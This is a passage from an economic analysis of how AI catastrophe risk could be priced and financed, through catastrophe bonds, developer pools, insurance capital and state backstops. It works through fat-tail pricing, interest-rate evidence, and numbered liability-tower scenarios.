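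Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity". Suppose a bond's chance of total loss is either 0.5% or 5.5%, and the two seem equally likely. The average is 3%, so an investor who cares only about averages should treat the bond like any other with a 3% chance of total loss. An investor who wants to be safe under either figure will charge as if the chance were 5.5%.

Even the first investor has reason to ask for a higher return when buying several AI bonds. Holding many bonds limits the damage from bad luck on any one of them, but doesn't help if the investor has misjudged the risk of them all. If the investor spreads $100 million over a hundred such bonds, the average yearly loss is either $500,000 or $5.5 million, and spreading the money over more bonds does not narrow that range.

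### Fat tails

Investors also have to judge how much worse the next disaster could be than the last. Suppose they all agree that the chance of an AI loss above $1 billion is 2% a year. Some might think the chance of exceeding a given loss halves each time that loss doubles (a fat tail), while others think it falls by about 18% with every extra $1 billion (a thin tail). The average yearly loss in each layer is then as follows.

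| Layer | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $46 million | $83 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $46 million | $17 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $46 million | 25 cents |

The two views give similar odds of a loss above $10 billion, one in 500 a year with the fat tail and one in 300 with the thin one, so a century of records would not be enough to tell them apart. They differ enormously on losses above $100 billion. With the fat tail, each tenfold increase in loss size adds another $46 million to the expected annual loss, without limit.

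Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that ignorance about how a system works is enough to produce fat tails, even if people learn from all the evidence they get. That evidence comes from ordinary years, so people can learn little from it about extremes.

Weitzman's example was the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 studies gave roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Including the gases that warming would release from the ground raised the temperatures at those same probabilities to 10°C and 20°C. Weitzman called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but the argument depends only on the general shape of the tails. In Weitzman's model, the expected value of a little more consumption after a catastrophe is infinite unless the economist adds a limit from outside the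 model, such as a value for human survival. Nordhaus (2010) replied that this holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk.

The problem is milder for a catastrophe bond, because investors cannot lose more than they put in. Leung and colleagues list a bounded maximum loss as one condition for insurability, and a bond meets it by design. For example, a bond that covers losses between $5 billion and $6 billion has an expected loss of 0.36% with the fat tail and 0.81% with the thin one. The difference is big for an investor, but a higher multiple could cover it.

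A state that promised to pay all losses above $6 billion should expect to pay $37 million a year with the thin tail. With the fat tail, it should expect to pay $102 million a year if losses could not exceed $1 trillion, and an unlimited amount if losses had no upper limit. A market might therefore produce a usable price for the middle of a tower but almost no information about what the state would owe at the top.

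### Reading AI risk from interest rates

No AI bond exists yet, so some economists have looked for investors' beliefs about AI in the prices of other assets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start with real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save. They also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should push interest rates up. In the standard model,

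real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction.

A 1% yearly chance of extinction should add about one percentage point to real interest rates. A rise in economic growth from 2% to 30% a year should add 28 points if γ, which measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time, equals 1.

Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real rates. In the original version of their argument, a 2023 online essay, they pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that investors either did not expect such powerful AI within that time or were badly wrong about it. Share prices are a worse guide because fast growth raises profits but also the interest rate that investors use to discount them, while fear of extinction lowers share prices.

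*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. A longer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covered 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

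In the paper's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of either the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, by about 0.1 percentage points, or growth in consumption, by about 0.05 points. So news of faster progress apparently made investors expect less from AI or fear it less. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Both affect prices identically in this model, so bond data can't distinguish between them.

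The effect is also suspiciously large. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added up the first study's estimates and found that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. In the simple model, that means the yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome fell by 3 percentage points, so it must have started at 3% or higher.

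Björkegren then added open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. The effect across all 47 models was close to zero. Perhaps investors expect open and closed models to benefit different people, but with so few releases it is hard to rule out coincidental timing.

Theorists disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), implied higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi list other reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. For example, the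 gains might go to rich households that save most of their income, or higher tax revenue might make government debt safer.

Government bond yields are hard to use in pricing an AI catastrophe bond because fears of different disasters move them in opposite directions. Government bonds would still pay after a disaster that people survived, so fear of such a disaster makes them more attractive and lowers their yields. Fear of extinction raises yields. If an investor fears both, the two effects might cancel out and leave the price of a government bond unchanged.

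### Why extinction has no price

After human extinction, nobody would be left to collect a payout or regret a loss, so m in the spread formula is zero, and p × m is zero however likely extinction is. An investor could therefore accept a bond that defaults only on extinction for no extra return, and a developer would have no reason to pay for the cover.

Extinction risk also doesn't affect the spread on a bond that covers smaller disasters. Suppose a bond has a 1% chance of defaulting in a disaster that people survive, with an m of 3, and there is a separate 2% chance of extinction. Extinction would wipe out the investor's government bonds as well as the catastrophe bond, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The safe interest rate might rise by about two points, but the spread stays at about 3%. Andrews and Farboodi argue more generally that the relative price of two assets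 that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value.

Short of extinction, m would probably rise with the size of the disaster until banks, courts or governments stopped working, and then collapse. A trust holding US Treasury securities would protect well against a power grid failure, but it would be worth little if the Treasury itself stopped functioning.

Reti and Weil argue that their bonds would make both extinction and smaller catastrophes less likely. They might, if the same precautions prevent both. But investors would not lower the coupon for a developer that halved its chance of ending humanity and did nothing about smaller disasters. That developer would save money only if the safety index used to set Reti and Weil's surcharge included extinction risk, and the organization running the index would have to decide how much weight to give it.

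### What an unsold bond would reveal

Reti and Weil think even a failed bond sale would be useful, because it would signal that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that developers know far more about their systems than buyers do and that the bonds are complicated, so someone still has to pay for an expensive assessment before a bond can be sold. They think bonds cannot replace standard-setting, underwriting and auditing.

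The spread formula supports the doubters because one price can't identify three unknowns. Suppose investors insist on a spread of 12% and the developer refuses to pay it. The investors may think the chance of loss is 2%, with an m of 3 and a k of 6 points, but they could just as well think it is 5%, with an m of 1.8 and a k of 3 points. The failed sale shows only that investors wanted a higher spread than the developer would pay.

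Small bonds also give investors little reason to research the risk. An investor who holds $10 million of a bond and discovers that the chance of loss is 3% rather than 2% can avoid $100,000 a year in expected losses, which would hardly pay for a serious examination of a frontier model. For a $500 million holding, the same discovery would be worth $5 million a year. So if a market ever produces good information about AI risk, it will probably do so only after growing well beyond the first few bonds.

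Comparing several bonds would be more informative than studying one. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger, attachment point and term, m and k should be about the same for both. With an m of 3, spreads of 12% and 9% would mean that investors thought the first developer's chance of a disaster was one percentage point higher. Investors might be wrong, but the difference would give regulators a reason to ask what they were worried about. The comparison would not work if each developer wrote its own trigger.

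### Imagining disasters before pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that pricing the tail risk is difficult even before anyone estimates a probability, because nobody can list everything that could go wrong. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who uses only past catastrophes treats the worst event on record as the worst one possible.

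The paper's remedy is to combine storytelling with underwriting. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist making a nerve agent with an AI system's help and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and what it would cost. An agency combines and publishes the results, and the process starts again with a new story. The paper argues for keeping the writers and underwriters independent, and for working on several kinds of risk at once.

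Suppose the only AI disasters on record have a 10% chance of happening each year and cost $500 million each, for an average loss of $50 million a year. Adding a scenario for a cyberattack with a 1% annual chance and a cost of $20 billion raises that estimate by $200 million. Adding one for an engineered epidemic with a 0.2% annual chance and a cost of $200 billion raises it by another $400 million, to $650 million a year. The estimate is still too low if there are dangers that nobody has described.

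Almost all of the new total depends on probabilities that the underwriters have had to guess. A detailed scenario helps them add up the damage, but it makes the probability harder to judge, because each added detail makes the scenario less likely, even though it can make the scenario seem more likely. They would do better to estimate the chance of any attack of roughly that kind and size. The paper predicts that underwriting will calm exaggerated fears as well as correct complacency. That is plausible for estimates of damage, but less so for probabilities, because underwriters have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

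In August 2026 Carpenter and colleagues proposed an annual AI exercise for insurers, modelled on the Treasury's terrorism data call. Research groups have already played out scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but they have not systematically estimated the losses. Insurers could supply those estimates, and the government can require them to take part. The Treasury's data call covered an estimated 700 or more insurers in 2017, while Lloyd's had 57 firms in its 2023 disaster exercise.

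One objection to pricing this risk is that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb at one address, could be global and could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already know how to price many of the consequences, such as a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, whatever part AI played in causing them. They add that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. That comparison is a little optimistic, since the American terrorism insurance market still relies on a federal promise to pay.

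But the exercise would be cheap. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run, about what a developer would pay in coupons for $50 million of cover at Reti and Weil's prices. Investors would still have to supply p* themselves, but an AI version could show them which losses would occur together and which companies would have to pay.

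## How much money the stacked layers could supply

Even if investors, insurers and developers agreed on a price for AI's tail risk, their available capital would limit how much of it they could cover. Insurance markets have well over $1 trillion of capital, but nearly all of it already backs coverage for hurricanes, house fires, car crashes and other familiar losses. An AI tower could use only a small part of that capital, so most of the money would have to come from a handful of developers and the state.

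### Capital in the insurance markets

Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Estimates vary for total insurance-linked capital, which includes these bonds and similar private deals. The broker Gallagher Re put the total at $147 billion in mid-2026 (Gallin, 2026, *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn*). The rating agency AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter projected $130 billion for 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Third-party reinsurance capital projected for 6% growth to $130bn in 2026*).

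This money is part of a larger stock of reinsurance capital. The broker Aon puts the total at $800 billion (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). AM Best's estimate is again lower (Intelligent Insurer, *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn*).

American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, had a surplus of $1.3 trillion in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P/C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). The surplus is what they would have left after paying everything they expect to owe. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, put it at $1.27 trillion at the end of 2025 in its *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report* (2026).

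| Source of capital | Size | 1% of it | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds | $67.6 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| All insurance-linked capital | $130–147 billion | $1.3–1.5 billion | $6.5–7.4 billion |
| Global reinsurance capital | $705–800 billion | $7–8 billion | $35–40 billion |
| US property and casualty surplus | $1.3 trillion | $13 billion | $65 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money more than once.

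Nobody knows what share of the catastrophe bond market would go to AI, but cyber risk is a useful guide. Nearly four years after the first cyber bond, such bonds make up perhaps 1% to 1.5% of the market and supply only about 0.5% of all cyber cover. The largest raised $300 million, according to Artemis. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that AM Best expects sales to stay modest until the cyber insurance market grows. Investors know much more about cyberattacks than about AI disasters, so a 1% share for AI looks optimistic for the first few years, and 5% would be a remarkable success.

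The case for a higher share is that investors currently have more money than they can easily place. Artemis found that in the second quarter of 2026, new bonds grew by an average of 32% between the first announcement and the sale, and most sold at a lower spread than the sponsor first suggested. But property catastrophes, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, accounted for more than 99% of the quarter's sales. Over the first half of the year, bonds for other risks, such as cyberattacks and terrorism, raised only $385 million out of almost $18 billion.

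Reinsurers and insurers have far more capital, but they limit how much of it they risk on any one customer. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) cites an anecdotal estimate that even a large company can buy only about $750 million of cyber cover. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, put the cost of a single cyberattack in 2024 at $2.87 billion. Insurers' total capital is therefore a poor guide to how much cover they would sell to one AI developer.

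### What a larger bond layer would cost

Reti and Weil propose a coupon of 10–14%, so the yearly cost rises in proportion to the cover. The last column of the table compares that cost with $32.6 billion, twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

| Cover | Share of today's bond market | Yearly cost | Share of Anthropic's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.7% | $50–70 million | 0.2% |
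| $5 billion | 7% | $500–700 million | 1.5–2.1% |
| $10 billion | 15% | $1.0–1.4 billion | 3–4% |
| $100 billion | 148% | $10–14 billion | 31–43% |

A large developer could afford $10 billion of cover, and five developers sharing one bond could easily afford it at $200–280 million each. Finding enough investors to buy the bond would be harder. The average bond sold in the second quarter of 2026 raised $236 million, so raising $10 billion would take about 42 bonds of that size. The largest, for the insurer State Farm, raised $1.5 billion.

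Investors could not currently supply a $100 billion layer at any price developers would pay. The whole catastrophe bond market grew by $6.3 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. At that rate, raising $100 billion would take more than 14 years, even if all the growth went into AI bonds.

The price would probably rise long before then. The average multiple was 4.82 in the spring of 2023, when money for catastrophe bonds was scarce, compared with 2.29 in the spring of 2026. If demand for AI cover raised its price by the same proportion, $10 billion of cover would cost $2–3 billion a year.

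Developers willing to spend $10–14 billion a year could save the money instead. At 4% interest, those payments would build a fund of $100 billion in about six to nine years, and the developers would keep the money if no disaster happened. A bond, however, provides its full cover from the first day, so it makes more sense as temporary cover while a fund grows than as a permanent source of very large sums.

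### A pool with four paying members

Suppose five developers each promise to pay $5 billion if any of them causes a disaster. The developer at fault is probably insolvent, so the pool can supply only the $20 billion owed by the other four, not the full $25 billion promised.

The disaster might also halt the four firms' business. If each had just enough money to pay what it had promised and then lost half its ability to pay, the pool would collect $10 billion. If each lost 90%, the pool would collect $2 billion, or 8% of the original $25 billion.

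Members with money to spare would make the pool much more reliable. The table shows what the four could pay together.

| What each member could pay before the disaster | No loss of ability to pay | 50% loss | 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

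A member that loses a share f of its ability to pay can keep its promise only if it started with at least the promised sum divided by 1 − f. For a 90% loss, that is ten times the promise. American reactor operators must prove every year that they could pay an assessment. A regulator could ask AI developers for similar proof, but it should test what each company could pay after a disaster at a rival, because a healthy balance sheet in an ordinary year is little evidence of that.

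The four would also suffer unequally, because some belong to large, profitable companies and others depend on investors. If two paid and two defaulted, the pool would have $10 billion.

The nuclear pool supplies most of the $16.3 billion in the American tower. It would lose about 1% of its assessments if the owner of a single reactor failed, but some companies own many reactors. If a company that owns 20 of the 95 reactors failed, the pool would lose 21%, about as much as the AI pool loses when one of its five members fails. Ownership of the world's ships is much more dispersed.

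If attackers used the same trick to misuse two AI companies' models, only three members would be left to pay two groups of victims.

### Four losses in one tower

In a generous tower for 2026, the developer at fault might pay the first $5 billion, with up to $500 million of it coming from ordinary insurance. The other four developers would pay the next $20 billion, and catastrophe bonds the next $5 billion. The state would pay for losses from $30 billion up to $100 billion, the cap on the US terrorism programme.

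The bond layer is the most optimistic part, since it equals the top of the range that Reti and Weil think the market could reach within years. If bonds supplied the same share of this tower's private cover as they do of cyber cover, they would provide only $150 million. However, a bond that starts to pay when losses reach $25 billion might have an expected loss well below 2%, and so might cost less than 10–14%.

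The private layers end at $30 billion. Trout and colleagues call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale", meaning that conventional private markets can hardly insure them.

| Loss, in billions of dollars | Developer at fault | Four other developers | Bonds | State | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 900 |
| 13,000 (a million deaths) | 5 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 12,900 |

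The developer can handle the $1 billion loss without help from the other layers, provided it still has the $5 billion.

The private layers cover only $30 billion of a $100 billion loss, and the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima is above $100 billion. If the state made no firm promise to cover the rest, as is true for large American reactors, victims would depend on the legislature for the other $70 billion. Doubling every private layer would still leave the state with $40 billion to pay.

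For a $1 trillion loss, the whole tower would pay a tenth, including 3% from the private layers. Published scenarios include losses this large. Trout and colleagues note that in many plausible cyber catastrophes, the output at risk in North America and Europe over five years quickly reaches trillions of dollars.

However, much of that lost output would never become a claim on the tower. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lives and property. Most of the rest came from frightened people and businesses spending less, which no court would have ordered anyone to repay. If an AI disaster costing $1 trillion had the same proportions, the lives and property lost would be worth about $373 billion, still nearly four times what the tower could pay.

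When US agencies judge safety rules, they assign a dollar value to preventing a death. The Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million, which puts a million deaths at $13 trillion. That is in line with the direct health losses of more than $10 trillion that Trout and colleagues cite for COVID-19 in the United States, where the disease killed over a million people.

Courts do not award damages by this measure, which reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Even if courts awarded only $2 million for each death, damages would total $2 trillion, far more than the tower's $100 billion. Divided equally, the $100 billion would give each bereaved family $100,000, with nothing left for people who were injured or lost property. The private layers alone would provide $30,000 per family.

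Enlarging the private layers cannot solve this problem. All the capital held by the world's reinsurers and America's property and casualty insurers, about $2.1 trillion at most, would cover 16% of the $13 trillion. Spending it all would leave those companies no capital to back their other policies.

### One disaster can empty several layers

The tower can supply these amounts only if each layer has its money when the disaster comes. But an AI disaster could bankrupt the developer, frighten its rivals' customers and cause a stock market crash at the same time.

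A pool can look sound on average and still be unreliable. Suppose each of the four surviving developers has an 80% chance of being able to pay its $5 billion, and otherwise pays nothing. The pool would collect $16 billion on average. If each developer's ability to pay were independent of the others', the pool would collect less than $10 billion only about 3% of the time. If a single shock determined whether all four could pay or none could, it would collect nothing 20% of the time.

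A loss of confidence in AI could do harm well beyond developers, including to people who own no AI shares. According to Global Reinsurance, the Swiss Re Institute found that AI-related investment accounted for as much as half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, with the effects concentrated in asset prices, profits and balance sheets.

Insurers are exposed to AI harms even if they sell no AI cover, because they invest their customers' premiums. Suppose an insurer has $300 million of assets and expects to owe $200 million, leaving a surplus of $100 million. A 10% fall in the value of its assets would reduce that surplus by $30 million before it paid any AI claims. Insurers that hold mostly safe bonds would lose less, but capital measured at $800 billion or $1.3 trillion in a good year may be considerably smaller when someone needs it.

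A crash could not stop an existing catastrophe bond from paying, but it could make new ones very hard to sell, because pension funds and other investors might need their remaining cash elsewhere.

The state's largest cost might be lost tax revenue. If the slowdown in Trout and colleagues' worst case cost $3 trillion of output, and the federal government normally collected 17 cents in tax per dollar of output, it would lose $510 billion. That is more than seven times the $70 billion it had promised to the tower. The US government could probably borrow both sums, since investors often buy its bonds during financial panics. A smaller country with a frontier developer might find this much harder.

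The next table compares the $100 billion loss in the original tower with a bad case. In the bad case, the developer has spent most of its reserve and can supply only $1 billion, including insurance. The other four have lost 90% of their ability to pay.

| Billions of dollars | All layers pay in full | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault | 5 | 1 |
| Four other developers | 20 | 2 |
| Bonds | 5 | 5 |
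| State | 70 | 70 |
| Unpaid | 0 | 22 |

The private layers now supply $8 billion instead of $30 billion, and most of it comes from the bonds. The $22 billion gap lies in the lower part of the tower. A bond that covers losses between $25 billion and $30 billion pays its full $5 billion but nothing extra to fill a gap below it. The state's layer doesn't fill the gap either, unless the law requires the state to cover defaults, in which case its share rises from the promised $70 billion to $92 billion. Legislators should therefore decide in advance who pays when the pool falls short.

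### What guaranteed cash costs

Money held in a trust, like the money behind a catastrophe bond, is safe from most of these problems. Developers could protect their $5 billion shares in the same way by depositing them in advance instead of promising to pay later.

Each $5 billion deposit would cost a developer $550 million a year in lost returns if the money earned 4% in the trust and could have earned 15% in the business. Each developer's share of the $5 billion bond layer's cost would add $100–140 million a year. A fully funded private tower of $30 billion would therefore cost each of the five developers about $650–690 million a year, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

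Promises cost members almost nothing in a year without a disaster, but they bring in only $2 billion in the bad case. Deposits would provide the full $25 billion, including the share of the developer at fault. For companies that could cause $100 billion of harm, 2% of revenue does not seem too much to pay for that certainty.

Finding the cash would still be hard for a developer that is losing money, though less so for the industry as a whole. Trout and colleagues estimate that technology companies spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and spending in 2026 has already passed that figure. At $400 billion a year, these companies spend $25 billion in about 23 days, but some of them would not belong to the pool.

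The cost of relying on deposits alone becomes prohibitive somewhere between the tower's middle two losses, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Each developer would have to deposit $20 billion to guarantee $100 billion, which would cost it $2.2 billion a year, or about 7% of Anthropic's revenue. To guarantee $1 trillion, each would have to deposit $200 billion, which would cost it $22 billion a year, or two-thirds of that revenue.

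As a cheaper compromise, developers could deposit part of the money and promise the rest. If each deposited $1 billion, victims would have $5 billion at once, and the deposit would cost each developer $110 million a year. The state could then advance the remaining $20 billion and collect it from the surviving developers over several years, as Japan did with its nuclear operators. This would protect victims from delay, but the state would bear the loss if the developers never recovered.

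Even a fully funded trust pays out only once. After a large disaster, the surviving developers would have to find another $25 billion and persuade investors to buy new bonds, probably while their businesses were shrinking. Until they did, the losses from a second disaster would fall on the company that caused it, the state and the victims.
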